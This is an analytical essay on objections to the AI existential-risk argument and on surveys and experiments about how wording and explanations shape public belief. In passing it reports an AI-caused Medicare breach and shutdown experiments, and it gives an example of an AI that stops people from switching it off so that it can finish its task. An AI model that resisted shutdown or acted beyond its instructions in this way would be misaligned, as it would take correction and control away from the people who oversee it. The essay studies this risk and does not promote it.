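Events have weakened the public's version of this objection much more than the researchers' version. The Medicare breach alone makes it hard to maintain that AI only does what people tell it to. But models now understand what people mean far better than they did in 2022, as the researchers expected. It remains unclear whether models will still act on that understanding when they are much more capable.

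### "It isn't conscious and doesn't want anything"

Few of Rethink Priorities' respondents raised this objection, and nobody knows how common it was among the researchers. Some of the researchers wanted to discuss consciousness, but Gates tried to steer them away from it because the danger doesn't depend on it. This made the interviews more efficient, but we can't tell from them how much the subject matters to people.

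*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a study by Ladak and Caviola in which people doubted that even very human-like future AI would be sentient, often because it wouldn't be biological. If the AI risk argument required machines to be conscious, most of these people would probably reject it at step 1.

But step 1 requires only a system that plans and acts to bring something about. Gates compared the danger to people stepping on ants, not out of hatred but because the ants are in the way. Of the common objections, this one rests most clearly on a missing premise, the special meaning of "goal". A listener can accept the reply without changing their mind about consciousness.

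A better version of the objection leaves out consciousness and concerns the source of an AI's ambition. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Optimists repeatedly argued that AI is designed, not evolved, and so lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people. Supporters of the risk argument reply that instrumental convergence requires no inborn drive. The best answer to that is Thorstad's distinction between finding power useful and pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity. At this point both sides understand the argument and disagree about step 3.

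AI agents have made the objection that a machine without feelings can't pursue goals less relevant. A user who watches an agent try a second method after the first one fails can see it pursue a goal, whether or not it feels anything. Agents have done less to settle whether AI would want power, because an agent can try hard to finish a task without wanting power.

### "It is too far away"

More than a fifth of the public's objections included the idea that AI was not a threat yet. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people treated this as enough to end the discussion, as if a future danger needed no attention now. They may have had unstated reasons, such as expecting plenty of warning. Otherwise they were missing a premise about how fast AI improves and how long it takes to prepare.

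Among the researchers, 73 said at some point that general AI would arrive eventually. About a third of these gave a date within 50 years. Another 21 said only that it would never happen. Some thought that machines couldn't be creative, that AI would need a body, or that scientists would first have to understand the brain. Of the 30 people who said "never" at any point, nine also gave a date during the conversation.

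The standard reply is that safety research takes a long time, so it should start early. The interviewees countered, reasonably, that it's hard to predict how a system will fail before anyone knows what kind of system it will be. Gates was sympathetic to this argument. People who worried about AI in the 1950s, for example, knew nothing about modern neural networks and could hardly have made them safe. If powerful AI were 300 years away, it would be sensible to wait.

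The objection briefly seemed stronger in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* says that many had expected a big step towards AGI. GPT-5 set records on benchmarks, but technical bugs overshadowed the release, and many people felt it was worse than its predecessors in everyday use.

Since then, no common objection has lost more force than this one. The growth in time horizons has made very distant dates hard to defend, and AI has solved open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can't create anything new. The point about the 1950s largely no longer applies, because researchers can now study the kind of system they are worried about. AI remains weak at physical work, and agents do much worse on messy jobs than on tidy tests. People who still think AGI is distant can point to both weaknesses, but these are reasons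 to expect a delay of years rather than centuries.

### "The real danger is bad people"

Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misaligned AI. Eleven said that humanity faced other, more dangerous large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and some interviewees brought up nuclear war. In the UCL survey two years later, Karanam quotes a researcher who was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about people using much stupider AI to harm others.

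In December 2025, a version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, interviewed 80,508 Claude users for the company's study *What 81,000 people want from AI*. It asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued, and Claude also categorized the answers. Malicious use came up in 13.0% of interviews, and uncontrollable AI or extinction in 6.7%. About 11% of interviewees had no concerns, and many of them saw AI as a neutral tool, like electricity. The interviewees had all found AI useful enough to keep using it, so they may worry less about it than other people do.

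Someone can accept all four steps of the AI risk argument and still think that criminals will do more damage first. This objection therefore reflects a disagreement about priorities rather than a gap in knowledge, unless the person believes that a tool can cause harm only when somebody intends it to.

Supporters reply that society can work on both dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds no empirical support for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It adds that people may need to study extreme scenarios to prevent human failings from causing a disaster. Still, governments have limited money and attention, and misuse already has victims. An objector can add that work on misuse would be useful even if the AI risk argument turned out to be wrong. Some of that work would also help if the argument were right, since better computer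 security hinders both hackers and rogue AIs.

More capable agents are also more useful to criminals, which has made the worry about misuse more pressing. But no criminal ordered the Medicare breach, so it undermines the claim that only bad people are dangerous.

### "It is science fiction"

About ten of Rethink Priorities' 342 objectors mentioned science fiction, far fewer than campaigners who worry about sounding like science fiction might expect. The researchers brought it up mainly to complain about the public, and many were tired of hearing about *The Terminator*.

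The usual reply to the objection that AI risk sounds like a film plot is that an idea can appear in films and still be true, and that the risk argument doesn't involve machines that hate people. Both points are correct, but the resemblance is still a reason to ask for better evidence, because a good story makes events easy to imagine and people tend to overestimate the chance of things they can easily imagine.

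*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, by Gates and Burns (December 2022), reports how 28 researchers who had published machine-learning papers rated several introductions to AI safety. They rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. An essay by Cotra did badly, and the least popular introduction was by Carlsmith, whose six premises are among the most careful statements of the argument. The researchers complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

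Gates and Burns concluded that texts machine-learning researchers write for their colleagues would work better. Commenters on the study objected that most of Steinhardt's series isn't about existential risk, so readers may have liked it because agreeing with it meant accepting less. The study also measured whether people liked a text, not whether it changed their minds or whether they could restate its argument. Since the authors' names weren't hidden, some readers may have been rating Steinhardt's reputation.

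Some AI safety researchers share these complaints. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field and asked what mistakes the field had made. Common answers included relying too heavily on theoretical arguments and putting people off with weird or extreme views. Seven of the 17 agreed to some degree with the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly disagreed.

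Researchers now have more of the evidence that the 28 readers wanted. In 2022 they had mostly thought experiments and simple games to show a sceptical colleague. Now they also have experiments on shutdown and records of misbehaving agents. But a reader who objects to speculation can accept all of this evidence and still reject step 3.

### What remains when both sides know the argument

Podcast guests who have thought about AI for years might disagree about different things than survey respondents who answer in two minutes. Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from the Fridman interviews. They used language models to break each argument into its premises and find where opposing arguments first diverged.

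| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Present or past facts | 39% | 19% |
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

The guests' arguments contained many facts, but opponents rarely disagreed about them. For example, correcting facts would not settle the disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both consider extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AI the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and stresses that there is no second chance after extinction.

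LeCun and Yampolskiy gave separate interviews, and might have resolved some of their disagreement if they had talked to each other. For 76% of the conclusions across all topics, the language models also had to fill in premises that speakers left out, and human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers. But the pattern is plausible, and it limits what better public knowledge of AI could achieve. Someone who learns how developers train a chatbot will stop objecting that it only does what it is told, and may then adopt LeCun's position as easily as Yampolskiy's.

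Speakers stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts outright, but left about a third of their causal claims unsaid. Listeners therefore hear more about what AI can do and when it will improve than about why a capable system would seek power or why people couldn't stop it. Informed opponents disagree most about these last two questions.

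## Experiments on the words used for AI

People explaining the AI risk argument can call the same software a "computer program", "AI" or an "agent", and each term may give listeners a different picture of it before the argument begins. Several experiments have tested this by changing the words people read. A label on its own affects first impressions, but human-like phrasing within a longer text seems to change opinions very little.

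### One system, several names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, showed each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms for a system and told them nothing else about it. Participants rated how far they agreed, for example, that the system had intentions or that humans could control it. In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a human manager or a system judged a worker's calls with customers or assigned him a piece of machinery to maintain. When a system made the decision, the story used one of six terms for it.

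| Term | Human-like (1–5) | Controllable (1–5) | Trust it to judge a worker (1–7) | Trust it to assign maintenance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 3.52 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.69 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.43 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.93 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.64 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 3.91 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
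| Human manager | – | – | 4.61 | 5.38 |

"Artificial intelligence" sounded the most human-like of all ten terms, but its score of 2.39 was still below the midpoint of the scale, so on average people leaned against the idea that AI has a mind. "Decision support system" scored almost as high, at 2.33, so the glamour of the word "AI" can't be the whole explanation. "Artificial intelligence" also sounded harder to control than "robot" or "computer program". The gap with "computer program" was 0.39 points, a little over half the typical spread between people who saw the same term. That could matter when someone is deciding whether people could always switch such a system off.

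No label was the most trusted for every task. People trusted a system called a "sophisticated statistical model" more than one with any other label to judge a worker, but less than one with any other label to assign maintenance. When Langer and colleagues asked whether the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, the label made no detectable difference. They suggest that the comparison led people to think of every system as "not a human".

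The experiments predate ChatGPT, and people who now use a chatbot every day may react differently to "AI". The first experiment also had only about 40 people per term. The results are still a reason to be careful when comparing polls, since people with the same opinions may answer a question about "algorithms" differently from one about "AI".

### Machine, tool or companion

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to four groups (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). Three groups each watched a different video of up to five minutes, which presented language models as machines that predict the next word, tools for getting work done, or companions. The fourth group watched no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental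 capacities, such as remembering things and feeling tired.

The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups. The difference was about half a point for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for capacities the researchers labelled emotional (2.15 against 1.62), but there was almost no difference for bodily capacities. The companion group again gave higher ratings in a second experiment in August 2025, which had 604 new participants and used ten of the capacities.

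The companion video changed more than the vocabulary, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of claims than about the effect of words. The narrator said that talking to a language model is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you", and the video showed the model as a robot, while the other videos showed a box. Viewers who believed the narrator had been given new and doubtful information. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so people did generalise from what they heard.

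The machine video explained next-word prediction quite well, but its viewers attributed about as much of a mind to language models as people who had watched no video. This is evidence against the idea that a short lesson on how chatbots work will stop people from seeing minds in them. The lesson may have made people a little more alert. When a chatbot contradicted itself, viewers of the machine video accepted its answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. But overall, the choice of video didn't detectably change how much people relied on the chatbot.

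People who thought that language models have intentions also tended to think that they have free will and self-awareness, so the statistical analysis put intentions in the "emotional" group. In the second experiment, the five capacities from that group averaged about 2.2 out of 7, while five cognitive ones, including reasoning and intelligence, averaged about 5.2. These Americans were willing to call a language model intelligent but not to say that it intends anything. If a speaker arguing that AI is risky tells them that AI systems will have goals, they may well take this as a claim about consciousness.

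### Taking the human-like words out

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording by comparing versions of articles that made the same claims in different words. It used seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The results cover the 815 participants who passed a reading test, all Americans with no background in computer science. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

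When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. There was only one sign of an effect, a weak one, on whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

To check whether any text could change people's minds in one sitting, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles warning of AI's dangers. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Views on loss of control may be hard to change, or the group of 97 may have been too small, so the finding that wording doesn't affect fears of losing control is less secure than it looks.

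An earlier experiment also found that human-like wording had little effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people which of two invented products they trusted more, one described in human-like terms and the other in plain ones. When people thought of themselves as the user, they chose the human-like description 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the human-like description for personal assistants. In the first of two rounds they preferred the plain description for drones, but this preference disappeared when the researchers used a different kind of human-like wording, so it may have been due to chance.

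These results are compatible with the first experiment. People who see only the term "artificial intelligence" have no other information to judge by, so wording should affect them more than it affects people who have read eight pages about language models. It should therefore matter most in headlines and poll questions. None of the experiments tested the effect of reading for years that AI "thinks", and an effect too small to detect in an afternoon could add up over that time.

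### The comparisons people choose

People also make their own comparisons for AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common themes were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 1% compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

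The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. "Teacher" and "friend" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. This doesn't necessarily mean that more people believed AI has a mind, because Cheng and colleagues used a language model to score each metaphor by whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". A student who calls AI a teacher because it explains algebra therefore counts as describing something human-like. The rise may partly reflect what people had started using chatbots for. In the two later video experiments, ratings of language models' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 over nine months.

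Some of the metaphors come close to ideas in the AI risk argument. About 4% of people chose a genie or another magical being. In many stories, a genie grants a wish exactly as worded, with terrible results, much like the boat that collected points and never finished its race. But people who mentioned genies were mostly thinking of seemingly magical powers. One of the 2% who chose an animal compared AI to a dog that learns tricks through rewards. That fairly describes reinforcement learning, and it is a better starting point for explaining misaligned goals than the common belief that programmers write out the rules.

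People's metaphors for AI correlate with their attitudes to it. Demographics and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted it, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People may trust AI because they see it as a friend, or call it a friend because they already trust it, and a survey can't establish which. Experiments on other subjects suggest that a metaphor can sometimes change opinions. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people who read about crime described as a virus were more likely to favour rehabilitation than people who read about it described as a beast. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes a similar 2020 experiment with AI, which introduced a travel chatbot to different groups as, for instance, a "toddler" or a "shrewd travel executive".

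### Six words from the risk debate

None of these experiments varied the words "goal", "wants", "alignment", "safety", "AGI" or "superintelligence" in a statement of the AI risk argument. There is at least indirect evidence of how people understand some of these six terms.

| Word | Specialist meaning | Everyday meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whatever a system plans to bring about | A conscious aim | People group intentions with self-awareness and doubt that language models have either |
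| Wants | Reliably acts to bring something about | Feels a desire | On average, people lean against attributing human-like traits, including desires, to "artificial intelligence" |
| Alignment | Getting a system to pursue reliably what its makers or users intend | Straight wheels, or political agreement | A third of AI experts had at most heard of "the AI alignment problem"; little is known about the public |
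| Safety | Preventing serious harm from AI, including loss of control | A product that won't hurt its user | Polls find strong support for it but seldom ask what people mean by it |
| AGI | AI about as capable as people across most mental work, though definitions vary | Often none, since the letters mean nothing to a newcomer | Even surveys of researchers define it differently or not at all |
| Superintelligence | AI far beyond people across most mental work | A genius, or a very fast computer | The Future of Life Institute described "superhuman AI" before asking about it, so the answers don't show what a label alone conveys |

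"Safety" may cause the most confusion because everybody already knows the word. When voters tell pollsters that safety should come before innovation, some are perhaps thinking of extinction and others of children talking to chatbots. Researchers also use the word broadly. Hou and colleagues, for example, asked whether safety testing can prevent people from using AI for harmful purposes, which is a question about misuse. A company could truthfully tell a worried voter that it spends heavily on safety when it means that it filters out obscene images.

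By contrast, few newcomers will think they know what "alignment" means in this context, so they are more likely to ask. But speakers can overestimate how well even experts know the term. Field chose "the AI alignment problem" as an example of a widely known term, on a par with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but many of the experts surveyed knew little about the alignment problem.

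Two people who both expect "AGI" within five years may think they agree when one is imagining a system as capable as a competent office worker and the other a system that does better research than any human scientist. Only the second system would make step 3 of the argument, in which AI systems gain power, look much more likely. Writers can avoid this confusion by replacing the abbreviation with a one-sentence definition.

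### Is it fair to say that an AI "wants" something?

Critics of human-like language for AI object to it on logical grounds, and also say it makes people trust AI too much or misjudge what it can do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends writing "generates" instead of "thinks" and "error" instead of "hallucination". It adds that describing AI as an agent can hide the people and companies responsible for it. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* concedes that the plainer wording may feel awkward at first. So far, the experiments only weakly support the complaint about the effect on readers.

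The complaint about logic is much older, and these experiments have no bearing on it. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to colleagues who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's advice to call such a part "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. Similarly, a speaker who says that an AI "wants" to survive may have assumed what the argument was supposed to prove.

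Defenders reply that "wants" is often the shortest accurate description of what a system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain complex behaviour: by its physical causes, by what the system is designed to do, or by treating the system as an agent with intentions. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves fairly well by assuming it wants to win, and hardly at all by thinking about electric currents. "It generates moves" is true but doesn't help the player predict them. Plain words can also favour one side. "Tool" suggests something with no goals of its own, which is what people dispute about future AI, and "computer program" makes a system sound easier to control.

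Both sides could accept a version of McDermott's test, which is to replace "wants" with a description of behaviour and see whether the argument still works. For example, "An AI that wants to finish its task will resist being switched off" becomes "A system that reliably chooses actions that finish its task will also choose actions that stop people from switching it off, if it can predict that being switched off would leave the task unfinished." The longer sentence still makes sense, so the argument doesn't depend on a feeling of desire. But the argument does assume that the system will treat its own off switch as just another obstacle, which is easier to see in the longer version.

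"The AI wants power" does worse on the same test, because an agent can work hard at a task without seeking power. A listener who has accepted "wants" in the sentence about the task may not notice that the sentence about power needs separate evidence.

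## Experiments that put the argument to people

Using a different term for AI has little effect on people's opinions once they have a full text to read, but explaining the danger might have more. Several researchers have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is, shown them an argument or a warning, and then asked again. The average answer usually rose a little, although most people didn't change theirs. Many of the studies had no comparison group, so the argument may not have caused all of the rise.

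### Articles, videos and short texts

The Existential Risk Observatory campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each that it ran in the United States and the Netherlands in 2023. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video. The material included a 500-word explanation from Vox and a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, with larger increases after videos than after articles.

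The study had no control group that watched an unrelated video, so we can't separate the effect of the argument from a demand effect, where participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. Someone who is asked the same question again right after watching a video titled "Elon Musk LAST WARNING" can easily guess which way the answer is supposed to move.

The participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. After reading the article or watching the video, 40% of them on average ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. That figure counts only upward moves, so it would be above zero even if people had reshuffled their lists at random.

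When the group asked people for such a list, more than 90% left AI out and named things like climate change, asteroids and pandemics. This fits badly with an average estimate of 13.5%. A few very high answers may have pulled the average up, but many people probably give a sizeable percentage when a question asks for one, even if they had never thought of the danger before.

In a pilot study, Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. He then asked how the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. Seventy-nine per cent said they were more concerned. But Wilson had not measured their concern beforehand, and some people may have given that answer to be polite.

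The comparison between the four texts is fairer because all the readers answered the same question. A story about gradually losing control scored highest, and an explanation of instrumental convergence scored lowest. With about 25 readers per text, those differences could easily be due to chance.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky wrote. He made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

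*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

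| How much they had already heard of the argument | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about it before and moved up.

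Newcomers changed their estimates most, as inferential distance predicts, since they had the most steps to learn. But all the groups started with about the same estimates. If learning the steps makes the conclusion more believable, people who already knew a great deal should have started higher than newcomers. Newcomers may have started as high as the others because only unusually worried ones spend an evening on a book with that title. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support any explanation.

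There are many reasons to doubt that another audience would react the same way. Soares, who gave the talk, is a co-author of the study, and people may have wanted to please him, although they answered anonymously. They had chosen to come, and 93% of them agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left early because they weren't impressed, the average rise is too high. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only at the end, when people who had enjoyed the talk might feel in hindsight that they had known very little.

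The size of the change is also approximate, because people picked one of seven ranges and the average uses the midpoint of each. Someone who went from 39% to 41% would have crossed into the next range and been counted as a rise of 20 points.

Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had heard only a little, whose average went up by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs and gained clarity. I'm less sure it is good news, because people who first hear a case mainly from one of its most committed supporters are often more certain than people who have heard several replies to it. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, so we don't know how much of either change lasted.

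### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its ten arguments for existential risk from AI on members of the American public. Its report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, covers four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy, but they are more useful than most research in this area because people read the actual steps of an argument and one group read something irrelevant for comparison.

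Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. The first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points. In a group of 500, that is about 100 people going up and 75 going down. If each of those 175 people had tossed a coin to choose a direction, a gap at least that wide would appear about 7% of the time, so even the direction of the effect isn't certain.

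In the first poll, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts thinks this was because the first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, since estimates went up overall in the later polls without them. The objections on AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* are only a sentence or two each, and the page includes no replies to them. One is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly come to dominate them.

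A sceptic could take this to mean that the argument persuades only people who haven't heard the objections. Alternatively, people may lean towards whatever they read last, in which case adding a reply to each objection would raise the estimates again. One reader, who called the reversal "embarrassing (as a human)", suggested trying this.

#### The control argument

The irrelevant passage argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, though AI Impacts introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, ahead of eight real arguments for existential risk, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of that risk.

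The music passage works like the placebo in a drug trial, where researchers have to show that the drug does more than the placebo. Although the passage has no bearing on extinction, people rated it more compelling than most of the real arguments. A high rating for "compelling" therefore can't be good evidence that people followed an argument or accepted its conclusion.

The changes in people's estimates are slightly more convincing, because eight of the ten real arguments had a larger effect than the music passage. But if the groups were equal in size, each argument had about 45 readers, and a typical one would have led about nine of them to raise their estimates and seven to lower them. The ranking therefore depends on the answers of a few people. The result also casts doubt on studies like the American and Dutch one, which report a rise but have no control passage to compare it with.

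A commenter on the LessWrong version of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that the passage may be a good argument that AI will contribute to music, and that people may have rated it on that basis. That would make their ratings more sensible, but the question about how compelling an argument is would still be useless for measuring belief in AI risk. Some individual answers are hard to explain. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

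#### Which arguments did best

The ranking may not be reliable, but the arguments that raised estimates most were about human processes getting out of hand: people using AI to impose a future that others would hate, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. The standard argument, about capable agents with the wrong goals, was in the next group. This matches opinion polls, in which more people fear humans misusing AI than AI acting on its own.

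The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments. AI Impacts found this interesting because people who worry about AI risk constantly cite experts. The public may not care what experts think, but it is just as likely that respondents took the experts' numbers seriously. The argument includes typical expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which are something like 0.4% to 5%, so someone who trusts experts and had answered 24% would have a good reason to lower their estimate.

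### How the answer format changes the answer

AI Impacts had some people type a number, while others used a slider or clicked on a range. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Someone whose estimate stays at 10% might land on 8% the first time and 12% the second, and would count as persuaded.

Sliders have advantages when researchers ask a question only once. In research on health, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people give fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100% on a visual scale than in an open box, especially if they aren't good with numbers. Answers on the visual scale also seemed slightly more valid. But sliders may still be a poor way to measure whether people have changed their minds.

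People who chose from ranges gave much lower estimates from the start. Their choices included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made a low answer seem acceptable. At Harvard the lowest range was "under 5%", labeled "very unlikely or impossible", so a person who thought the chance was one in a million had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 4%.

The largest effect of this kind came from the public survey. The typical estimate of extinction risk fell almost a million-fold when people answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee wrote that the researchers "were all pretty surprised by the magnitude". The employee expected a smaller effect on experts, who had already formed considered views, and on superforecasters, who are used to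 probabilities. A reader replied that even a smaller effect could be a thousand-fold drop, which would still change the debate.

A rise of one or six points looks tiny beside these effects. A researcher who uses the same format for everyone can still compare groups, so the differences between groups are worth much more attention than the percentages themselves.

### What randomised studies found

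Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and some British. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about either AI ending humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between the groups.

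The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on worries about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggested that the headlines might distract people from those harms. The third experiment, which was larger, found no drop. Regardless of which headlines they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause the everyday harms than the catastrophic ones.

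This is the most trustworthy result in this area, because the samples were large, the control group was randomly assigned, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The headlines also gave the conclusion without the steps leading to it. A bare warning can still influence people, which is a little awkward for the theory of inferential distance. A similar rise after a full explanation might therefore come from the warning in it.

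*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a study that comes close to testing what the explanation adds. In October 2025, 403 American adults rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI for the website Clearer Thinking. About half of them, chosen at random, saw one sentence defining each problem. The others also read a longer description. The longer description of superintelligence included a short version of instrumental convergence and the off-switch problem, with the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible.

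The longer descriptions raised concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, too little to distinguish from no effect. Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference is too strong. With only about 200 people per group, the study probably could not have ruled out a rise of a quarter of a point, the size of the effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The 0.14 is also an average over all 16 problems, which include chatbot romances and low-quality content, so the effect of the superintelligence text could have been larger or smaller. Superintelligence came 13th in the ranking of concerns, and misinformation came first.

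Another randomised study tested whether people worry more if they hear that AI will arrive sooner. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the work of Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that transformative AI would take people's jobs by 2026, some by 2030 and some by 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment. But the earlier dates generally didn't worry them more than the later ones, and none of the forecasts changed their views on policies such as job retraining or a universal basic income.

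The survey took place in March 2024, less than two years before 2026. According to ScienceBlog, most people did not change their minds about when automation would affect them, so they may not have believed the dates. Either way, the result is discouraging for campaigners who expect the public to grow concerned once it hears how little time is left, although the study was about jobs and not extinction.

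### Extinction, jobs or a real incident

Some campaigners have decided to talk to the public about something other than existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) defend this choice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, arguing that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger that nobody has ever experienced. They even suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message of existential risk.

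An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children were also very effective. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test provides good evidence about which messages people prefer, but it can only rank them. The least popular message may still influence people, as the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did. The test also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

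It also did not test the three psychological reasons, and the results fit the first one poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death, and they did moderately well. In focus groups, people who talked about children kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. People seem able to think about death when they can picture how it would happen, so a lack of familiar experience is a more likely reason.

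The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, wants to create public demand for regulation, and the advice to talk about jobs and children may well suit that purpose. But it won't help anyone understand the AI risk argument, and people who join a campaign over jobs may leave when the government offers retraining.

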